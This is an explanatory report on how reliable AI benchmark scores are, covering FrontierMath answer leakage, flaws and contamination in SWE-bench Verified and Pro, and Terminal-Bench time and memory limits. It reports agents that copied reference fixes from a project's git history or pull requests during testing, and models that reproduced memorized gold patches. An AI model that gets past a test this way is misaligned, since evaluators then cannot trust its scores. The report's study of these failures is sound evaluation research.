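The lower score in April is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. Epoch AI's outside test used a different model under different conditions. It also did not compare familiar problems with unfamiliar ones, since OpenAI had the problem statements and most of the solutions.

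### Known and withheld solutions

A better test for leakage is to check whether a model does better on problems whose solutions its developer has than on the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* makes this comparison for a later OpenAI model. Tiers 1–3 are the main set, and Tier 4 is a harder set that Epoch AI added in 2025.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Private problems | 290 | 48 |
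| OpenAI has the statement | 290 | 28 |
| OpenAI has the solution | 237 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro where OpenAI has the solution | 52% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro where Epoch AI withholds it | 42% | 55% |

If OpenAI had trained the model on the solutions, the model should have done better on problems whose solutions OpenAI had. It did better on them in Tiers 1–3 and worse in Tier 4, but Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* notes that five were in the withheld set.

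These results make large-scale memorization unlikely for the two later models, but they are weak evidence against a small effect. The standard error of the ten-point difference in Tiers 1–3 is about 7.5 points, so an advantage of five or ten points from leaked solutions could easily go unnoticed. The results also don't show whether the o3 preview benefited in December 2024.

Withholding a solution does not guarantee that a problem is new to the model. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one Tier 4 problem, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint.

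### The scores in 2026

The dispute over 10% and 25% now matters mainly as history. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports Epoch AI's results from June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on Tier 4. Epoch AI tested both models in its standard harness at maximum effort. Anthropic did not have the access to the solutions that OpenAI had, so a developer can evidently reach a high score without it.

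In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, a page that compares models, now lists a top Tier 4 score of 100%, so the test can no longer separate the strongest models.

The 2026 scores come from a corrected set of problems. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The new version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, corrects 135 of the original 350 problems and drops another 12. OpenAI's 25% and Epoch AI's 10% both came from earlier versions, so neither figure accurately measures how many valid problems o3 could solve. Secrecy may have helped the errors go unnoticed, because few outsiders could check the problems.

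### What 50 hidden problems can settle

A hidden set has to be large enough to detect the difference it is meant to test. Epoch AI planned to withhold 50 problems. On a set that size, the score of a model with a true rate of 10% has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 50), or about 4.2 percentage points. A claimed score of 25% would be about 3.5 standard errors above the true rate, so 50 problems would be enough to cast serious doubt on it. A claimed 15% would be only 1.2 standard errors above, and such a model will often score that well by luck. A tester who wants an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 15% from 10% needs roughly 300 problems.

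AgentSWE has only six hidden cases per creation task, far too few to measure one agent precisely. Its main finding is still convincing because the drop was large and occurred across eleven attempts.

A low hidden score also does not show why an agent did badly. Someone has to read the error messages and the code, as Wang and colleagues did, to find out whether the agent crashed, overfitted or faced harder tasks. Agents score lower on *SWE-bench-secret*, a set of 457 unpublished coding tasks modelled on a public benchmark, than on the public tasks. *SWE-bench-secret* attributes this to unfamiliar problems, but the secret tasks could also be harder.

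### How a hidden set leaks

Each score a developer receives from a hidden test contains some information about the answers. Suppose a developer submits two versions of a system whose answers differ on only one of 50 problems, and the score rises from 10% to 12%. The developer now knows that the second version's answer to that problem is correct.

The winner's curse applies to hidden sets too, even when nobody intends to cheat. If a team submits 20 versions that each have a true solve rate of 10% on such problems, and their successes are independent, the best score on the 50 problems will average about 18.5%. The visible cases in AgentSWE's benchmark tasks worked like a leaking test set, because the builders kept changing their agents in response to the scores. The researchers kept the hidden cases useful by giving the builders no feedback on them.

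Running a test on a semi-private set can also expose the problems, because the evaluator sends them to the model company's servers. The evaluator keeps the answer key, but a company that stored the problems could have its staff or a stronger model solve them. A promise not to store or train on the data reduces this risk, but the evaluator usually cannot check whether the company has honored it.

When a model's weights are public, the evaluator can run it without going through its developer. Epoch AI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 through the hosting company Fireworks "for data security". It first checked on public benchmarks that the model performed equally well on Fireworks. Fireworks returned so many errors that Epoch AI scored a random sample of 100 problems instead of the full set, which made the result less precise.

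*SWE-bench-secret* offers another arrangement, in which researchers submit their agent and the owner of the tasks runs it. This hides the tasks from the people who built the harness, but if the agent calls a company's model over the internet, the tasks still reach that company.

### Who wrote, paid for and holds the test

OpenAI's role in FrontierMath gave it advantages even if it never trained on the problems. It could study which problems its models failed and direct its research towards those areas of mathematics. Epoch AI could not give other companies the same material without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Readers who saw the benchmark in November 2024 therefore could not take OpenAI's funding into account.

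Payment for testing is less concerning when the paying company gets neither the solutions nor control over the results. xAI paid Epoch AI to test its Grok 4 model and supplied computing credits. Epoch AI says it signed no confidentiality agreement and kept full editorial control, and it published a Tier 4 score of 2%. The payment still deserves disclosure, but it does not raise the same concern about leaked answers as OpenAI's access to FrontierMath.

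AgentSWE is no longer a held-out test, because Wang and colleagues have published its hidden cases and grading rules so that others can repeat their work. The October results remain valid, since the builders did not have the cases at the time. But a model that scores highly next year may have trained on the published cases.

Epoch AI's newer test does not use a secret answer key. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 problems that were unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so the grader does not need to know the answer beforehand. Epoch AI allows one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

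People and AI systems have since solved 17 of the 68 problems. Every model that Epoch AI had tested by late October had training data that ended before the first of those solutions. Later models may train on the published proofs, so only the problems that remain unsolved will stay free of leaked answers.

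## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro: leaked answers and faulty tests

SWE-bench's tasks come from public software projects, whereas FrontierMath's problems are secret, so anyone who gathers training data from the web can collect SWE-bench's answers along with its questions. In 2026, OpenAI found serious faults in SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation less than five months later.

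### How a bug fix becomes a task

Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, a site that stores every past version. Users report bugs in "issues", and programmers propose fixes in "pull requests", usually with tests of the new behaviour. The project's maintainers then accept each fix or ask for changes.

SWE-bench builds its tasks from these records. Each task starts with the code as it stood just before a fix that maintainers had accepted. The programmer's edits serve as the reference answer, called the gold patch, and the programmer's tests serve as the grader. The original benchmark has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects.

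The agent receives the old code and the text of the issue, and must produce a patch, a set of edits to the code. It never sees the tests. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second group already passes and should still pass, which checks that the patch hasn't broken something else. The agent solves the task only if every test passes.

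The programmers wrote these tests to check their own fixes, so a test may depend on a detail of one solution. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks to remove the unfair ones. The 500 that remained became SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies used for two years as a standard measure of coding ability.

### The 138 tasks that o3 often failed

By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

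The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions over details that weren't in the issue. In 18.8%, they were too wide and checked for behaviour that nobody had asked for. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The task pylint-4551 has tests that are too narrow. The issue is a request to make a diagram-drawing tool show the data types that programmers declare in their code. The programmer who fixed it wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`. The tests import that function by name, but the name doesn't appear in the issue. If an agent displays the types correctly but gives its helper a different name, it fails because the tests stop with an import error before checking any diagrams.

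The tests for sympy-18199 are too broad. The original pull request fixed three bugs in one mathematical function, and the tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. If the other 362 tasks were sound, the rate for all 500 would be 16.4%, still well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI had once estimated. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The audit also provides little evidence about tests that are too easy to pass, because it left out the tasks that o3 solved reliably.

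### A ceiling that models broke through

If the 82 flawed tasks were unsolvable, an agent could solve at most 418 of the 500 tasks (83.6%) without cheating. The record of 80.9% is about 404 tasks, 14 fewer than that maximum.

Later models scored well above it. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's report on that model, gives the model's score as 93.9%. Morph, a company that sells access to coding models, lists 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. That is 475 of the 500 tasks, so Fable 5 must have passed at least 57 of the 82 flawed ones. Either many of the flawed tasks were solvable, or the model used information that was not in the task descriptions.

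OpenAI had already seen this with its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not specify. GPT-5.2's private reasoning included the fact that Django, a web framework, added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. The model could have learned this from Django's release notes without seeing the benchmark. But an engineer fixing the problem at the time could not have looked it up, because the release notes did not exist yet.

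Flawed tasks probably lowered GPT-5.2's score overall. Morph lists the model at 80.0%, or 400 of the 500 tasks. If the 31 surprising successes were all among the 82 flawed tasks and all counted towards that score, GPT-5.2 solved 369 of the other 418 tasks, or 88.3%. Its score would then include 31 doubtful passes, but also 51 failures on tasks where it may never have had a fair chance.

### Testing whether models remember the answers

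OpenAI also tested for contamination directly by having GPT-5 question three models: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, the gold patch and the tests, and allowed it 15 turns to get the other model to reveal anything it had memorized. A judging model rated how much new detail each reply contained. A second judge checked the strongest cases to see whether GPT-5 had given away the answer in its questions.

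All three models reproduced material from some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word and named the file it came from. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, supplied the exact pattern the fix used to validate usernames.

GPT-5.2 was given part of an issue title about a database query when the username is missing. It produced the condition in the real fix, including a check for a missing password that the title does not mention, which shows that the model had been exposed to the fix. OpenAI calls the output the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the check two lines too early. There it would reject some valid logins, because Django would not yet have looked for the username under its other possible label.

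This is strong evidence that each model had seen some of the answers, but it does not show how much this raised the scores. OpenAI published selected examples but no count of affected tasks. It also reported evidence that models do better on problems they have seen, but gave no figures.

Anthropic tried to measure the effect on Mythos Preview's score. A Claude model estimated how likely it was that each patch was memorized, and Anthropic recalculated the results after removing suspicious tasks at increasingly strict thresholds. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead over the other models at every threshold. Copied text therefore probably doesn't explain the lead. The method would be less likely to catch a model that remembered only one useful fact, such as the name `edit_only`, and wrote the rest itself.

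### OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro, then retracts

In February, OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and advised other developers to use SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) explain how they tried to avoid Verified's problems. Of Verified's 500 tasks, 161 need changes to only one or two lines, so Pro excludes trivial edits. Pro's reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. People rewrote the issues, added lists of requirements and, where necessary, named the functions that the tests expect, which should have prevented failures like pylint-4551.

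To limit contamination, Deng and colleagues used public projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes software based on the code to share their own code too. They expected these licences to discourage AI companies from training on the code. They also bought private code from startups.

OpenAI's first check of Pro found some contamination, but less than on Verified, and no model could recite a complete gold patch. OpenAI then audited the 731 public tasks more thoroughly. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of them. Coding agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. In a separate review of the same flagged tasks, five engineers reviewed each one, and this identified 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the public set.

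The problems included missing requirements, misleading instructions and tests that were too strict. OpenAI also found tests that checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. It wrote, "we retract our earlier recommendation to adopt SWE-Bench Pro". The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* gives the date of the retraction as 8 July.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in this conclusion. It released GPT-5.6 Sol the same week, and Morph lists that model at 64.6% on Pro, against 80.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Five engineers reviewed each task, which makes the finding hard to dismiss, but outsiders can't check the individual verdicts because OpenAI did not publish its task labels in either audit (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*).

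### At least 105 passes on broken tasks

OpenAI notes that scores on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Part of this increase came from a change in run conditions. GPT-5 scored 23.3% when Scale AI capped the cost and stopped the agent after 50 turns. On Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, where most runs have no cost cap and allow 250 turns, GPT-5 at high effort scores 41.8%. Using that score as the starting point, the rise is 38.5 points instead of 57.

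A score of 80.3% means 587 passes. The engineers marked 249 tasks as broken and left 482 unmarked, so even a model that solved every unmarked task must have passed at least 105 broken ones to reach that score. With the more cautious count of 200 broken tasks, the minimum is 56.

Weak tests could account for many of these passes. For 9.4% of the public set, or about 69 tasks, the engineers most often chose insufficient tests as the main fault. If the model passed all 69, at least 36 passes would remain among the other 180 broken tasks, a success rate of 20%. Guessing could plausibly produce that rate, since a model can name a new function by following the pattern of the functions around it, as programmers often do.

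But 105 is the minimum, which assumes the model solved every sound task. If it solved 90% of them, it must have passed about 153 broken ones. Even if all 69 tasks with weak tests were among those, it would have passed 47% of the remaining 180. So many passes are harder to attribute to good guesses, which makes contamination more likely.

AI companies have acknowledged the possibility. Ganhotra quotes the note "labs have noted evidence of memorization" beside GPT-5.5's Pro score, and a similar footnote from Anthropic about Claude Opus 4.7. Researchers could use OpenAI's task labels to test the explanations, for example by checking whether models pass tasks with missing requirements far more often than they guess equally arbitrary names in new, unpublished code.

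Scores have continued to rise. Morph lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 89.9%. If that score is on the original 731 tasks, the model passed at least 175 of the 249. Morph also reports that Scale AI released a checked set of 642 public tasks in September 2026. Scores on the two sets are not directly comparable.

### Copying the fix from the project's history

An agent doesn't need to remember an answer if it can look it up during the test. Git, the software that most projects use to track their code, stores both earlier and later versions. If the benchmark's makers set the files back to an old version but leave the later history in place, the agent can find the fix in that history.

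Morph describes a March 2026 report that SWE-bench Pro's containers included each project's full history. An agent could search it for a function name, find the commit (saved change) that introduced the function, and print the reference solution. The person who reported the problem found that Claude Opus 4.6 did this on 21 of 100 tasks with the mini-swe-agent harness. An older harness had hidden the history folder from the agent's file listings. The maintainers of mini-swe-agent closed the report six days later, but Scale AI has not said whether its leaderboard runs used the corrected version.

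Opus 4.6 might have solved some of those tasks without help, so the 21% does not measure how much the score rose. In another case, a submitter asked Scale AI not to publish a result of 570 out of 731, saying that 371 of the entries contained traces of later versions of the code or of public tests.

Other companies have seen the same behaviour. While auditing a benchmark built on its own code, Superconductor noticed that one patch looked suspiciously like the real fix. The agent's log showed that it had searched the pull requests, downloaded the newer code, found the right commit and applied it.

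Looking for an existing fix is sensible at work, so this behaviour does not necessarily show an intention to cheat. But the score then measures how well the agent searches rather than how well it repairs code. Unlike memorization, copying from history leaves clear evidence in the trajectory. A benchmark's owner can largely prevent such copying by deleting the later history and blocking internet access.

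### Public, held-out and commercial tasks

Pro has three parts: the 731 public tasks, 276 commercial tasks from 18 startups' private code, and 858 held-out tasks from a separate group of public projects. Scale AI publishes scores for the first two. Morph lists these results for four models, all of which Scale AI ran in mini-swe-agent:

| Model | Public | Commercial | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
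| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

Each drop in this table has a margin of error of about 6 to 7 points, so three of the four are clearly larger than chance would explain. Contamination of the public tasks could explain these drops, but the startups' code may also be harder to work with. GPT-5.4's score dropped 10.9 points more than Opus 4.6's, which is only weak evidence that GPT-5.4 benefited more from familiar code, because that difference has a margin of error of about 10 points.

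Some larger drops are misleading. Morph compares GPT-5's 14.9% on the commercial tasks with its 41.8% on the public ones, a gap of 27 points. Scale Labs compares the 14.9% with an earlier public score of 23.1%, a gap of 8.2 points. The 41.8% comes from a later public run with looser limits, which therefore account for most of the 27-point gap.

The held-out tasks would make a fairer comparison because Deng and colleagues designed them to resemble the public ones. There are 858 held-out tasks, so a gap of more than about five points between the two sets would be unlikely to be chance. However, Scale AI keeps these tasks for its own analysis and says it will not put the scores on its public leaderboards. The scores could show that a developer had tuned its model to the public tasks, but they might not reveal that a model had trained on all of GitHub, because both sets come from public repositories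 and the model could have an advantage on both.

### Wrong patches that pass

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) regraded saved patches from the public leaderboards to find out how often SWE-bench's tests miss errors. They had a language model write extra tests for each task, then ran these on both the gold patch and the agents' patches. When the results differed, two of the researchers examined the code to decide whether the original tests were inadequate.

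In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data. The project's test used data with gaps in both x and y. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that removed the gaps from x and y separately and raised an error if the resulting lists differed in length. The patch passed the original test but failed a new one in which only x had a gap.

Yu and colleagues found inadequate tests in 26 of Verified's 500 tasks. Of the 584 patches that had passed those tasks, 92 were wrong. They also found errors in the program that reads the test results. For example, when Django printed a test's name and result on separate lines, the program recorded the wrong name and could lose track of the test. Their new tests and corrected program together exposed 169 wrong patches that had counted as passes.

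The effect on scores was small. The top ten agents each lost 0.6 to 1.4 points, which was still enough to create a tie for first place. The true effect may be larger, because the method works only on tasks that at least one agent has passed, and the extra tests may also have missed some errors.

Harness faults can also make correct patches fail. Morph describes a report that one way of running Pro's grader times out after 60 seconds. If a project's tests take longer, the grader marks the task as unsolved without showing an error. In another reported task, the agent is supposed to return an empty value according to the written requirements, but the test passes only if the value is "1", so an agent that follows the requirements fails.

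### Would the maintainers accept it?

Besides passing tests, software has to be code that other programmers can read and maintain, and a fix should not cause trouble elsewhere. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects in Verified to review 296 patches by AI agents and 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

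The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so some rejections reflect individual taste or changing standards. METR corrected for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore get an adjusted rate of 50%. The five models' adjusted rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below their benchmark scores. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

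Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions. In other cases, the patch had passed the tests but broke other code or did not fix the reported bug. METR found a much larger gap than Yu and colleagues did, partly because extra tests can catch incorrect behaviour but not code that is needlessly long or hard to maintain.

METR's study does not show that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, because each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after the maintainers' comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for current models.

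METR also checked for correct patches that the grader had rejected, and found them in only one of 27 issues. With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as 19%. OpenAI found flaws in over half of the tasks it audited, but it had selected tasks that o3 often failed, while METR looked at patches from just three projects. A task can also have unfair tests even if the patch that failed was wrong for other reasons.

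Newer benchmarks try to measure more of what maintainers and users care about. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) scores solutions against detailed standards for correctness and design, and gives zero to any patch that misses an essential requirement. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, about half its reported score on SWE-bench Pro, though the tasks are different. The score is a weighted total, not the percentage of patches that maintainers would accept.

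*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) tests whether agents can build whole web products through a series of requests. The strongest models passed up to 98% of the individual test plans but produced a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. Each product had an average of 32 plans, so even with a 2% failure rate, only about 52% of products would pass every plan if failures were independent.

To avoid leaked answers, some new benchmarks use code that models are unlikely to have seen. DeepSWE has 113 new tasks for public projects, with newly written solutions that, according to *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), were kept out of the projects' own code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private code licensed from companies, and its best agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code harness, scores 38.8%. That score comes from only ten tasks, so it is weak evidence of how the agent would do on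 another company's code.

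## Terminal-Bench 2: run conditions and submissions that contained answers

SWE-bench's problems came mostly from its tasks and tests. Scores on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, have also moved by ten points or more because some agents had more time than others and some submissions used a harness that gave the agent the answers.

### Eighty-nine tasks and one score per pair

The 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 are complete jobs, such as compiling a program, training a model or configuring a system. Each comes with a reference solution that shows one valid approach, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026).

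The leaderboard lists pairs of agent and model, where "agent" means the harness. An official entry consists of five attempts at every task, 445 runs in total, and its score is the percentage of runs that pass.

Many models appear twice, once in their developer's own harness and once in Terminus 2, the benchmark's reference harness. Terminus 2 works with any model and sends keystrokes to a terminal session, as *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes. Terminal-Bench's leaderboard for version 2.1, a corrected edition of the same 89 tasks, gives these scores:

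| Model | Developer's harness | Terminus 2 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 74.6% | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% | 70.3% | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% | 66.1% | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 74.4% | −8.1 |

GPT-5.5 leads Fable 5 by 0.3 points when each runs in its developer's harness, but trails it by 2.2 points when both run in Terminus 2. Most of these scores have a margin of error of two to three points, so neither result establishes which model is better. A copy of the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* puts Fable 5 ahead of GPT-5.5, 83.8% to 83.2%, and lists Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google's harness at 65.8% instead of 70.7%.

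### More time, higher scores

Every task has a time limit, and a submitter who changes it is running a different test. In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted an agent called OB-1 that seemed to have taken first place on Terminal-Bench 1.0, the original set of 80 tasks. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that the company gave every task a flat 30 minutes. Most tasks had a five-minute limit. OB-1 got more time than the limit allowed on 75 tasks, less on three and the same on two.

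The maintainers believed that OpenBlock had acted in good faith, and replaced the score with a footnote. The company soon resubmitted with the correct limits, and OB-1 came first again. So the extra time had not decided its rank, although other problems with OB-1 emerged later.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran 19 pairs of harness and model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1. More than half of the failed runs on 2.1 ended because time ran out. The share ranged from 18% of failures in Google's Gemini CLI to 68% in Anthropic's Claude Code. These percentages exclude runs that crashed for reasons such as a provider outage, which made up about 27% of the original total.

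A run that times out can still pass, because the grader checks whatever the agent left in the container. About 12% of the timed-out runs passed.

Time limits also explain most of a large difference in scores between harnesses. An earlier abstract by Buchanan and colleagues reports that switching OpenAI models from Codex, OpenAI's own harness, to Terminus 2 lowered their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by up to 29.9 points. Snorkel AI's table shows gaps of similar size for the same models. GPT-5.4 mini scored 66.1% in Codex and 36.9% in Terminus 2, while the larger GPT-5.4 scored 77.3% and 54.8%.

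The team then multiplied the time limits by 32, so a 15-minute limit would become eight hours. The gap for GPT-5.4 closed, and the gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank from about 30 points to 5. Given enough time, the models could evidently do about as well in either harness, but they worked more slowly in Terminus 2.

The original 30-point gap still matters to a customer who needs a server repaired within 15 minutes, and that customer should prefer the faster harness. Someone who leaves an agent working overnight would learn little from it, and the gap doesn't show that Terminus 2 makes the model incapable of the tasks.

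More time helped some models more than others. Smaller open models, such as Qwen 3.5 9B, solved more tasks as the time limit rose but levelled off below the stronger models. Buchanan and colleagues tested only some agents with the longer limits because of the cost.

### How much memory the container gets

Anthropic noticed that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the official leaderboard, and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in its computing cluster. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* explains this in terms of two settings, the memory and processing power that a container is guaranteed and the limit at which the system shuts the container down.

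Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory for each task. Anthropic used that amount as both the memory guaranteed to a container and the limit above which it was killed, so a momentary spike could end a run. The official leaderboard's hosting service let containers exceed the recommended amount temporarily.

Anthropic ran the same model in the same harness with six allowances, from strict enforcement (1×) to no limit at all. The results fall into two ranges:

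| Change in allowance | Cluster errors | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|
| From 1× to 3× | fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks | within chance variation |
| From 3× to no limit | fell from 2.1% to 0.5% | rose by almost 4 points |

Up to 3×, the extra memory prevented crashes, but most of the runs that would have crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond 3×, the score rose by more than twice as much as the errors fell, so at least some of the gain must have come from runs that would not have crashed. The extra memory let agents use methods that were impossible with less.

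In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing several large data-science packages, which works with plenty of memory but crashes a small container before the agent has written any code. Others implement the mathematics using only Python's standard library and succeed with either amount of memory. The memory limit therefore partly determines which AI model scores higher.

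The difference between the strictest and loosest settings was 6 points, or about five of the 89 tasks. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leads of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their configurations. That threshold is a rule of thumb based on one benchmark and mostly Claude models. On 227 SWE-bench problems, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

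Anthropic also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because its models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it did not measure this effect. Outside evaluators usually can't reserve hardware to avoid these slowdowns, as developers can, so their scores could be lower even if everyone follows the same written rules.

### The 28 repaired tasks

Before release, Terminal-Bench 2.0's tasks went through human review, automated checks and attempts to exploit them. Within months, users had filed more than 50 defect reports. Buchanan led the repair, which produced version 2.1 on 6 May (Terminal-Bench, 2026).

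The team used AI agents to collect evidence about each task, diagnose any defect and check the diagnosis by running the reference solution. People decided which repairs to accept. The automated process had a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4% against the final list of 28 defective tasks, which corresponds to flagging 35 tasks, 20 of them correctly. Human review was therefore necessary.

The instructions did not match the tests in 16 of the 28 tasks. In 12, something outside the task, such as a software package or website, had changed since the task's release. Eight had problems with the environment, including too little time or memory. Some tasks had more than one defect.

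The task query-optimize, which requires writing a faster database query, had several defects. The instructions specified the PostgreSQL dialect of SQL, but the tests required Spark SQL. The tests also required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions did not mention.

Five tasks account for most of the change in scores. The table shows the average pass rate over the tested agents for those five and for one task that became harder to pass.

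| Task | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | Parts repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5.0% | 80.0% | tests |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5.0% | 69.2% | instructions, environment, tests, limits |
| polyglot-rust-c | 5.0% | 66.7% | tests |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | 15.0% | 66.7% | instructions, memory |
| sam-cell-seg | 0.0% | 53.3% | instructions, tests |
| overfull-hbox | 53.3% | 36.7% | reference solution |

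Agents had often solved the first five tasks correctly, but the old tests rejected their work. For overfull-hbox, the old tests instead accepted wrong answers, because a broken setup provided no correct answer for comparison. Together, the changes in all 28 pass rates add about 4.2 points to an average agent's score, with 3.4 coming from the first five tasks.

The order of the agents hardly changed between the two versions. The rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order, and no agent moved more than three places. A reader who used version 2.0 only to tell strong agents from weak ones would have made few mistakes.

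Comparisons between close competitors were much less reliable. On 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 62.9% in Terminus 2. On 2.1, it scored 70.1% in Claude Code and 63.8% in Terminus 2. Claude Code went from 4.9 points behind to 6.3 ahead because its score with Opus 4.6 rose 12.1 points, the largest gain of any model-harness pair. Each score has a margin of error of two to three points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole reversal.

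The Chinese company Z.ai had already published its own corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing the containers alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code from 52.4% to 57.9%. One repair installed a utility whose absence had crashed the harness.

When a test checked for something the instructions didn't mention, Z.ai generally added the requirement to the instructions. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the test to accept any correct solution. They argue that stating what the test checks for gives the agent part of the answer. Their approach seems better for measuring skill, but it requires a test that accepts correct solutions its author did not think of.

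In version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers gave every task an eight-hour limit, and the leading models then rarely or never ran out of time. They also set memory and processor limits using Anthropic's method, fixed 19 tasks and removed eight.

The version number now shows what happens to old scores. A change in the first number means agents must run again because the tasks or resources have changed. A change in the second means the maintainers can regrade saved results with new tests, and a change in the third leaves old scores valid. Under this scheme, version 2.1 should have had a new first number, because it changed instructions and time limits.

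### The launch tables of September 2026

In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released new models with tables of scores on coding and other agent benchmarks. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the tables and found that many of the scores for competitors' models came from other sources.

OpenAI's row for Terminal-Bench 4.0 repeats four figures from Anthropic's table and adds one from Google's. Google stated that it used other companies' own figures for their models unless it noted otherwise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also says that Anthropic generally took competitors' figures from the competitors themselves or from public leaderboards.

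Copying a published score can be fairer than testing a rival's model in an unfamiliar harness. But as Marie points out, a company may give its own model the newest harness and the highest effort setting while using an older or less carefully tuned result for a competitor. The table then looks like a single experiment even though its scores come from different setups.

Some published scores for the same model on the same benchmark differ by too much to be chance. Marie found that Anthropic reported 26.9% for its Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench, while Meta reported 50.3%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the two companies reported 19.6% and 46.7%. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer's desktop, Opus 5 scored 75.4% in Anthropic's table and 68.3% in Meta's. Snorkel AI lists Opus 5 at 44.3% under a measure called binary accuracy, with a limit of 500 steps.

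The companies may have used different benchmark versions, harnesses, budgets or scoring rules. Without those details, a reader cannot tell which figure is closest to the performance a customer would get.

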